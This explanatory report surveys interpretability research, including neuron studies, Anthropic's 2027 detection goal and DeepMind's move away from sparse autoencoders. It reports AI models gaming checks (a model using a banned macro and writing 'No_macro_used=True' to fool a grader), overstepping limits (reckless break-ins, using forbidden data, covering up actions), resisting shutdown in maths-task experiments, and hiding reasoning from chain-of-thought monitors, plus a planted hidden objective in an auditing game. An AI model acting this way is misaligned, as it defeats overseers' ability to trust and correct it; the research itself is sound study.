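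Safety is the benefit that matters most to Amodei's argument, and Potts largely agrees with the critics that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. He calls this the "hardest-hitting" objection. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began flattering users to an extreme degree in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery or detected the problem in advance by examining the model's internals. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to point to. Anthropic's readings of Claude Mythos Preview's internals, published eight months later, are a better candidate than anything he could have cited then.

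Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of behavioural testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. He and Hendrycks therefore judge the safety record similarly but disagree about what to fund. Potts saw neural networks mocked as a dead end before they became central to AI, and he is wary of steering people away from a subject just because it has not yet produced results.

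### New evidence about single neurons

Part of the case against mechanistic interpretability is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers had largely accepted this and turned to sparse autoencoders. In 2026, several groups studied individual neurons again and found them easier to interpret than expected.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that explanations built from neurons could be as sparse as those built from SAE features, with no more parts. On a test of grammar, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

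*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata, brought the idea to a wide audience in October. Cammarata had worked with Chris Olah on some of the early studies that persuaded the field that networks tangle their concepts together. He now thinks they misread the evidence. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now believes the neuron was detecting a V shape they share.

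Cammarata argues that when a neuron seems to detect unrelated things, the explanation is usually how it developed during training. One neuron first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these were unrelated. If Cammarata is right, superposition is the wrong explanation for many of these cases, and researchers can study neurons without training an SAE first.

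Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts the two directions separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these half-neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says readers should treat the number as a rough guide.

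In November, his colleagues published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), of a newer Qwen model that sends each piece of text through only some of its sub-networks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to identify the passages that would activate them. That model was right 95% of the time, but the test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random passages, which usually have nothing to do with a neuron's description.

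Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, tested the older objections in a different way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. They used the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to tell which concepts are present partway through a model's layers. One neuron in an open Llama model fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The two subjects are almost unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John".

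Shone and Dunlap reported three findings:

- A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model's layers.
- It usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The first finding does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of text. The "John" neuron responds to at least two. An auditor who sees it fire learns that the model is more likely to write "John", but not whether the text is about hacking or scripture.

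### What readable neurons leave unexplained

These results count most strongly against Hendrycks and Hiscott's suggestion that models may not contain parts that people can understand. Three groups using different methods found that many neurons have recognisable roles. The results also weaken the complaint about labour, because AI agents can now write and test descriptions of neurons, whereas the Chinchilla study took months of human work.

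The BERT problem is only partly solved. A neuron always pushes the model's output along the same line, whatever the text, so a description of what the neuron adds should depend less on the choice of text. A description of when it fires still depends on the passages that researchers happened to use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asks Goodfire to try its methods on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters also proposes that you should learn more about what the model will do from an explanation than from reading the prompt.

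The argument from complexity holds up best, because a model can have simple parts and still be hard to understand as a whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each word or part of a word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If each of those neurons had a perfect ten-word description, a full account of a single step in the largest model would run to nearly three million words.

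Few people would need that full account. The grammar result from Arora and colleagues suggests that about 100 neurons may be enough to explain one narrow behaviour, and a person could read 100 descriptions in a few minutes. Deception is unlikely to be that narrow, since a model might deceive someone through thousands of neurons that each do something ordinary, such as recalling a name or choosing a polite phrase. To rule deception out, researchers would have to know how the neurons combine, including in situations they haven't tested.

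Other researchers reacted cautiously to Cammarata's essay, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* includes three of their responses. Potts, though optimistic about the field, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture. All three responded before the two November studies, which supplied some of the missing evidence. Nobody had independently checked the 90% estimate by the end of that month, when inneratom-ai announced plans to do so.

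Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) provides some early evidence on whether readable neurons help with safety. Neurons generally detected harmful text in open models better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they examined for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Hendrycks and Hiscott list this kind of forgetting among the successes of representation engineering, so the result is a reason to inspect a model's parts even after top-down methods appear to have worked.

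Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that support for mechanistic interpretability should depend on its track record. By that standard, the case for cutting support was stronger in May 2025 than in December 2026. Their advice to plan as if interpretability will fail has held up better, since researchers still can't use a model's neurons to predict how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation or to show that it has no dangerous tendencies.

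## Anthropic's own goal for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability" and wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal is easier than proving a model has no dangerous tendencies. Amodei didn't define "reliably", "most" or "model problems", and whether Anthropic is close to the goal depends heavily on what those terms mean.

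### What the goal leaves open

Amodei comes closest to listing "model problems" when he describes a "brain scan", a long-run aspiration that goes further than the 2027 goal. The scan would look for tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and the model's general mental strengths and weaknesses. The 2027 goal would be much easier to meet if it covered fewer problems. A tool that found only deliberate deception might then meet it and still miss the recklessness behind the break-ins of 2026.

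"Most" could mean 51% of problems or 95%. If every problem counts equally, replying in the wrong language matters as much as being willing to attack a company's computers. "Detect" could mean finding a problem nobody suspected or explaining one people had already noticed. Explaining a known problem is usually easier because researchers know where to look.

Amodei set no limit on false alarms either. Suppose a tool checks a model for 1,000 possible problems, of which ten are real. It finds nine of those but also raises false alarms on 5% of the other 990. The auditors then have about 58 alarms to investigate, and fewer than one in six is real. Whether such a tool is "reliable" depends on how much time the auditors have.

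The deadline of "by 2027" is ambiguous. Taken literally, it gave Anthropic about 20 months from the essay's publication, until the start of January 2027, but if Amodei meant the end of that year, the company had 32 months.

How to measure success is a harder question. Researchers usually test a detection tool by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. If they plant one flaw in each of 20 copies of a model and the tool finds 18, its measured success rate is 90%. With so few trials, though, the true rate for flaws of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

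Suppose that a model due for release has ten flaws that nobody planted. Four resemble the planted ones, and the tool finds 90% of flaws like these. The other six are unlike anything the researchers thought of. If the tool finds half of the unfamiliar flaws, it will find 6.6 of the ten on average, which is most of them. If it finds a tenth of the unfamiliar flaws, it will find only 4.2. The tool scores 18 out of 20 on the planted flaws in both cases, and planting more flaws of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two. In practice, the researchers also don't know that there are ten flaws, so they can't calculate the share they have found.

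### The auditing game

The blue teams in Amodei's early example were looking for a flaw planted in a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic planted the flaw, because the paper reuses the model in a later test.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the separate models that rate answers during training. Anthropic first trained Haiku on text that included fake documents about an invented study attributed to the University of Oxford. The study supposedly found that all reward models share 52 biases, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

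An auditor who noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe had found only a symptom. The aim was to discover the cause. The model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the training data. That data contained the fake Oxford documents, so an auditor who searched it for the right words could read a description of the flaw.

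Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may have helped for the same reason. In earlier experiments, AI agents acting as auditors found the hidden objective when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the fake documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE was in effect a complicated way of searching for incriminating text.

The game therefore supports Amodei's modest claim that interpretability tools can be useful in an investigation, but it is weaker evidence for the 2027 goal. The blue teams knew that something was wrong with the model, and a flaw that arises by accident may have no documents that describe it.

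### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

By September 2025, Anthropic had included methods from mechanistic interpretability in a pre-release evaluation for the first time. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes that evaluation.

The auditors worried that Sonnet 4.5 might be behaving very well in tests partly because it recognised them, which would make it look safer than it was. The model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. In one invented scenario, it managed a mine that was letting toxic waste into three villages' water. It refused to take part and explained that the prompt looked like a test.

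Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity at different stages of training, using scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. Several features had become more active during training, including one they labelled "fake or suspicious content". The researchers then suppressed these features by steering and ran the tests again. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases behaved worse.

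With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model running the mine kept maximising production after a clinic reported 47 patients with acute poisoning. In another scenario, it trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE", though it acknowledged that this broke the rules. Without steering, it had refused to use the data.

The best-known numbers from the audit are 0% and 8%. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's plans for interpretability, describes how subtracting a direction for test awareness turned a "suspicious" misalignment score of 0% into a more believable 8%. It is tempting to conclude that 8% was the model's true rate of misbehaviour and that the 0% was an act, but Anthropic's other results don't support such a strong conclusion:

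- In longer audits, where another AI model played out the scenarios, steering raised the rate of concerning behaviour but never above the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.
- Anthropic thought test awareness was probably only part of the reason that behaviour in tests had improved during training.
- In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, the features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned.

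Steering can show that a feature affects behaviour, but not why. Anthropic points out that the steering result also has an innocent explanation, since recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles without any strategy to deceive the testers.

The audit was a real but limited success as evidence about the 2027 goal. The researchers already had some warning from ordinary transcripts, because the model kept writing that it suspected a test. Interpretability showed that this suspicion affected the model's behaviour, even in some cases where the model didn't write it down. This revealed a fault in the tests more than a flaw in the model. Anthropic recommended making audits of a model's internals a standard part of safety testing, but it also called for more realistic tests. It said that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived scenarios would not give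 enough confidence about its behaviour in the real world.

### Tools that describe internal activity in words

A feature is hard to use in an audit because somebody has to work out what it represents. In 2026 Anthropic began using natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn a model's internal activity directly into English. An NLA described Claude Mythos Preview's removal of evidence as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

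An NLA has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes a list of numbers *h* from one of the model's layers and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the list. If its attempt is ĥ, training adjusts both parts to make this error as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result on a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activity and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

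This formula doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on ordinary summaries of text, then added a penalty for drifting too far from that starting point. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seemed to be in the plain meaning of the words.

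A bigger problem is that NLAs are often wrong. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that an NLA was right about general themes 64% of the time, but about specific details, such as quotations and numbers, only 24% of the time. For example, when the model processed a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several neighbouring words and give little weight to any single claim.

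Those error rates cover only claims about the text the model was reading, which researchers can check against the text itself. They can't do the same for claims about what the model believed or intended, which are the claims an auditor most wants to verify. The error rates for those claims might be higher or lower.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in a harder version of the auditing game, with an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. In some runs, the agent couldn't see the training data, and its NLA and SAE had been trained on general text that didn't include the fake Oxford documents. The agent found the cause of the problem in 12% of these runs when it had an NLA, according to The Decoder, and almost never when it had only conversations or an SAE.

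This is a clear advance on the original game, because the agent found the flaw without reading a description of it in the training data. Detection is still far from reliable. Ten independent attempts would give an auditor a 72% chance of at least one correct report, but the auditor would then have to pick it out from about nine wrong ones.

The researchers also knew in advance which layer to read, which an auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't. They placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer described some of the individual biases but didn't mention reward models.

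The amount of computation NLAs need also limits their use. An NLA writes about 500 words and word fragments for each list of numbers it reads, so a full reading of a 10,000-word transcript would produce roughly five million. The researchers consider full readings of much longer transcripts impractical, which rules out reading everything a model does during training. Auditors have to choose a few passages and may choose the wrong ones.

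Simpler tools, such as the J-lens, could cover more. The J-lens reads out concepts from a model's middle layers using only one fixed calculation per layer. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens. The original averages its measurements over many positions in a text, some of which are very noisy. The J++ lens sorts the model's activity into groups and mostly discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

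### Interpretability in the system cards

Anthropic's auditors have mostly used these tools to explain behaviour that someone had already noticed. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed that the model had begun to treat one user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English paired with untranslated replies.

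In another case, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 a rigged calculator that returned 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLAs suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the calculator, and a separate circuit-tracing method supported this explanation. The NLA descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone, so a monitor that flagged every mention of deception would have raised a false alarm.

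A system card released after Sonnet 4.5's has a section on another possible source of false alarms, which Anthropic describes as a model's "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If a model represents roleplay and lying in similar ways, a tool that looks for lying may react to harmless fiction.

NLAs have come closest to detecting unsuspected problems when used to measure test awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to describe 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 it never mentioned a test in writing. In a blackmail scenario where the model behaved well, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

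The researchers couldn't directly check what the model believed, so they tested whether the measure changed when it should. It generally fell when they made the scenarios more realistic, and it rose or fell when they steered the model towards or away from test awareness. Among 50 transcripts of real programming work, the measure flagged only two, both conversations about designing evaluations. This is good evidence that NLAs detect test awareness, but the percentages are rough. In the blackmail tests, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the 50 points often missed the sentence where the model expressed it.

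In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model yet. NLAs helped to explain an attempt by the model to mislead a grader. Although instructed not to use macros (small automated scripts), it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. It didn't mention a grader in its written reasoning, but The Decoder quotes an NLA description of the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

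Mythos Preview also tested whether Anthropic could find problems in time. Before letting its staff use the model as an agent, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment testing by a group that included interpretability researchers. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the system card, reports that the group ran about 12 lines of assessment in parallel and found no coherent hidden goals. The group missed the model's most concerning behaviours, which came to light later.

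The need for such tools has grown with newer models. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were wrong. Mythos 5 also didn't always put its thoughts about tests and grading into words. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Good test results are harder to trust when models often suspect they are being tested, whether or not they say so.

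### The October 2026 roadmap update

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The company hopes that stating its goals publicly will act as a "forcing function" and help different departments work together. One goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", concerned whether Anthropic's models behave in line with the document that sets out their values. It was separate from the 2027 interpretability goal and broader in scope.

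On 19 October 2026 Anthropic reported on its progress and retired the goal in its current form. It had kept the public constitution up to date and now used automated tests to measure how well each model followed the constitution. Interpretability had become "an important part" of its alignment assessments, and all recent system cards included interpretability results. But Anthropic had not tested its arguments for the models' safety as extensively as it had intended. It had also stopped routinely reviewing a sample of its training data, because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed.

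Anthropic said it wanted more time to consider which goals were most effective for alignment. The only alignment commitment it kept was to publish the latest constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on it. The roadmap still had dated targets for security, misuse, internal monitoring and policy, but none for interpretability.

Another entry in the same update is an example of a measurable goal. Anthropic had aimed to build an automated system for attacking its own safeguards that would find more substantial weaknesses than its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the same work. It compared the two on eight questions against each of three generations of its filters for biological weapons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, so Anthropic declared the goal complete ahead of schedule.

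Anthropic could test interpretability in a similar way by listing every serious problem found in a model after its release, then counting how many its interpretability audit had flagged beforehand. This test would miss problems that remain hidden, but it wouldn't rely on planted flaws. The phrase "an important part" describes how much Anthropic uses interpretability, so an outsider can't tell from it how many problems the research finds.

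### The December 2026 change of priorities

Jack Lindsey, whose papers on circuits had helped persuade Amodei that a breakthrough was near, announced a change in the interpretability team's priorities on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team's main project had been a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully by breaking a model into parts that people could interpret and describing how those parts interact to produce behaviour. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that it expected to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study models' thinking at other levels of detail, not always starting from the smallest parts.

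Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, describes the change as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

Lindsey's general reason is that Anthropic needs interpretability in its current safety work to understand misbehaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect future models. The team's main applied projects are monitoring misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team also continues to do basic research on how models think and how they apply what they learned in training to new situations.

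One specific reason is that black-box monitoring may be getting less reliable. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch a bad plan only if the model writes it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

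Even Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing down the middle step, so a greater ability to reason silently doesn't mean that a model is hiding anything. But a more capable model could work out a longer and more harmful plan the same way, and a monitor would see only the resulting action. This reason for the change would apply even if Anthropic's models had never caused an incident. It also supports Amodei's original argument that developers would eventually need a check that doesn't depend on what a model writes.

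Lindsey also points to the growing number of incidents that need investigating. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't supposed to take. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced its decision, and the company has to explain the answer to the public. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, but it is less clear how well current tools can answer them. In the investigation of Mythos 5's break-in, black-box experiments gave the firmest answers.

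Monitoring also puts the test-set principle at risk, because a developer that uses internal readings during training may be tempted to train the model against them.

The older kind of research was still making progress. In October, Cammarata at Goodfire had argued that individual neurons were easier to interpret than researchers had believed. But a complete account of a model was still far off, and safety teams needed answers about models already in use. Giving up full understanding as the main aim doesn't necessarily mean giving up the 2027 goal, because a tool can detect a problem without explaining the whole model. The new priorities may even bring the goal closer, though work that takes 6 to 18 months to pay off would do so between June 2027 and June 2028.

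### How far Anthropic has met the goal

Anthropic would have met its goal if the goal had been regular use of interpretability. It was new to the company's system cards in September 2025 and a normal part of them a year later. By then, Anthropic had used interpretability to show how test awareness affected Sonnet 4.5, trace Opus 4.6's language switching to faulty data, and explain some of Mythos Preview's actions.

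The goal was to detect most problems reliably, and the evidence that this has been achieved is weak. The best published result on the auditing game without training data is a 12% success rate, on a flaw that the researchers already understood. Results on problems that weren't deliberately planted are no better. The assessment of Mythos Preview at first missed the model's most concerning behaviours, and Anthropic's audits didn't predict how seriously its models would misbehave in the summer of 2026.

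Anthropic had some warning of the summer's incidents. It blamed them partly on biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and says it had described both traits in earlier system cards. These could generously be counted as detected problems, but the audits hadn't shown that the traits could lead a model to break into a real company, the fact that would have mattered most in deciding what the model could safely be allowed to do.

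If the deadline is the start of 2027, Anthropic had less than four weeks left on 5 December 2026 and was very unlikely to meet the goal. If it is the end of the year, the goal is still possible, but the tools would have to improve a great deal. They would need to find unfamiliar flaws without a hint about where to look, using few enough resources that auditors could check more than a few passages.

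Anthropic has been the main judge of its own progress. It set the goal, built most of the tools, planted the flaws and wrote the system cards. *Balancing rigor and utility* describes a related problem. Researchers who judge interpretability by its results on test tasks may not notice when a task stops tracking the danger they care about. Outsiders could help by planting their own flaws and keeping the details from Anthropic's auditors. Anthropic has said it will give embedded independent evaluators deeper access to its models and internal information, and it planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such work.

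## Google DeepMind's response

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers began changing direction before Amodei published his essay. In March 2025 they reported that SAEs did worse than a much simpler method on a practical safety task, and made SAE research a lower priority. In December they explained why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. That month they also released a very large set of tools for studying Google's open models, and by January 2026 Google was using probes to look for misuse of Gemini, its main AI model.

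Neither Google DeepMind nor its leaders are known to have officially replied to the essay. Nanda replied in a personal capacity in May 2025, and his team's posts about its strategy give the views of the researchers who signed them. The company's announcement of the new tools doesn't mention Amodei, and the team's longest account of its strategy doesn't mention his essay. Any response by the company has to be inferred from what its researchers did.

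### The March 2025 test of sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check whether an SAE's features are correct. They had instead scored SAEs on how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct the model's activity. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 trying to improve those scores. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

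In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with a simple alternative on a task that would be useful even to someone with no interest in interpretability. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google. A classifier had to flag harmful requests even when a jailbreak disguised them, and pass harmless prompts that contained alarming text, such as a question about the number of words in a request for help with a crime.

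The researchers trained their classifiers on 4,046 prompts and checked them on 1,014 more of the same kind. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To test whether the classifiers would work on unfamiliar material, the researchers used another 3,850 prompts with different sources and different jailbreaking tricks. For example, one jailbreak in the training set told the model to play a character in a coming-of-age show, while one in the unfamiliar set told it to act as an "evil confidant".

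The researchers compared the SAE method with a simple linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds up the results, and labels a prompt harmful if the total is high. The SAE method first converted the activity into features, then trained a classifier on between one and 50 of them. The researchers expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that uses every number might pick up accidental patterns in the training data, but a classifier limited to a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should not.

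Instead, the linear probe did better, with almost perfect results on all the prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't even separate the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones. A classifier with about 20 features could, and it also worked on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the model's activity to see whether the SAEs were losing relevant information. The scores below are the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

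| Prompts | Linear probe on the model's activity | Drop with the original SAE's reconstruction | Drop with the SAE further trained on chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.0 | 0.00087 | 0.0013 |
| Similar to training | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar prompts, using the original SAE's reconstruction lowers the probe's score to about 0.95. The probe then ranks a pair of prompts in the wrong order about one time in 20, compared with one in 1,000 when it uses the model's own activity. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

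This was a demanding test for SAEs because the linear probe scored 0.999, which left no room for a useful improvement. The SAEs had also helped the researchers clean the data. One of the SAE features that best separated the two sets of prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect punctuation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs helped but think they could have found the problems another way.

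The DeepMind researchers couldn't say why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or the SAEs may have missed the right concepts, which better training might fix. They may also have learned the accidental patterns just as well as the real ones. Discarding the features that seemed to track accidental patterns would address this, but cleaning the data had already had much the same effect.

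Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction, and they also relied on other studies. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which two members of the team co-wrote, found that simpler methods could match SAEs even at spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data. Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse, but Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find realistic tasks on which they did better.

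Without a list of a model's real concepts to check against, a later study tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore do well on the kind of score that Nanda's team had spent months improving and still miss most of the features it is supposed to find.

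The DeepMind team kept using SAEs to explore models and data but stopped prioritizing basic research on them, and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. Hendrycks and Hiscott later cited the experiment as evidence against mechanistic interpretability in general, but it does not support so broad a conclusion. The linear probe also uses a model's internal activity, and Smith and colleagues concluded from its success that developers could already use probes as monitors that need little compute.

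### Why the team gave up on full reverse-engineering

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on LessWrong. They wrote that the team had changed its strategy "over the past year", so the change began months before Amodei's essay. The team had once hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but now wanted to work directly on problems that people must solve for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to go well.

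The team was disappointed by its own progress and the field's. Larger SAEs captured concepts that smaller ones had missed, but their reconstructions still contained large errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Experiments that disable part of a network were also hard to interpret because of "self-repair", in which other parts take over the missing part's job. If one component normally supplies the word "Austin" and a second can replace it, a researcher who disables the first will see the same answer and may wrongly conclude that the first component does nothing.

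The models had also become harder to explain. A modern model may write thousands of words of reasoning, choosing each word with some randomness, and may use software tools and react to the results. The Dallas circuit covers how a model produces a single word. An explanation of why an AI agent deleted a file might have to cover thousands of such steps.

Nanda, Smith and colleagues suspect that networks contain both some readable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Researchers had made progress on the readable part but little on the rest. Nanda told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead.

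Nanda's team shared Amodei's sense of urgency. It wanted research to be useful within about ten years, and especially valued work that would help if AGI arrived in two to five. But while Amodei wanted more people to help build an "MRI for AI" sooner, the team thought an additional researcher would usually do more good by working on problems in current models, even with a very incomplete understanding of them.

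### How a proxy task works

The team starts with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well. Researchers usually can't test this goal directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would make them believe they had made progress towards the North Star.

The team then starts with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, steering, or training a probe. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the best way to suppress test awareness used a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts. Years of work on SAEs had not produced a better method for this.

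One of the team's own investigations shows the whole process. Its North Star was being able to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned is misaligned or has an innocent explanation. The researchers studied an AI model that solves maths problems one at a time by typing commands into a computer. The model learns that if it requests the next problem, the computer will shut it down before it finishes the set. It can also see the shutdown script. Models sometimes disable the script, even when told to allow the shutdown.

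The researchers began by reading the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the time one of Google's most capable models. Resisting shutdown could be a sign that a model is trying to preserve itself, but the chain of thought suggested a more mundane explanation. Gemini had been told both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. It couldn't do both, and it sometimes gave priority to the maths. If this conflict was the cause, telling Gemini which instruction took priority should end the resistance. When the researchers added a statement to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time.

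Nanda's team stopped there without examining the model's internal activity. The result is good evidence about Gemini in this situation, but it doesn't entirely rule out a worse explanation, since a model that recognised a test might also comply with a very explicit order. It also doesn't cover every model. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Nanda's team couldn't study the internals of those models because OpenAI hadn't released them.

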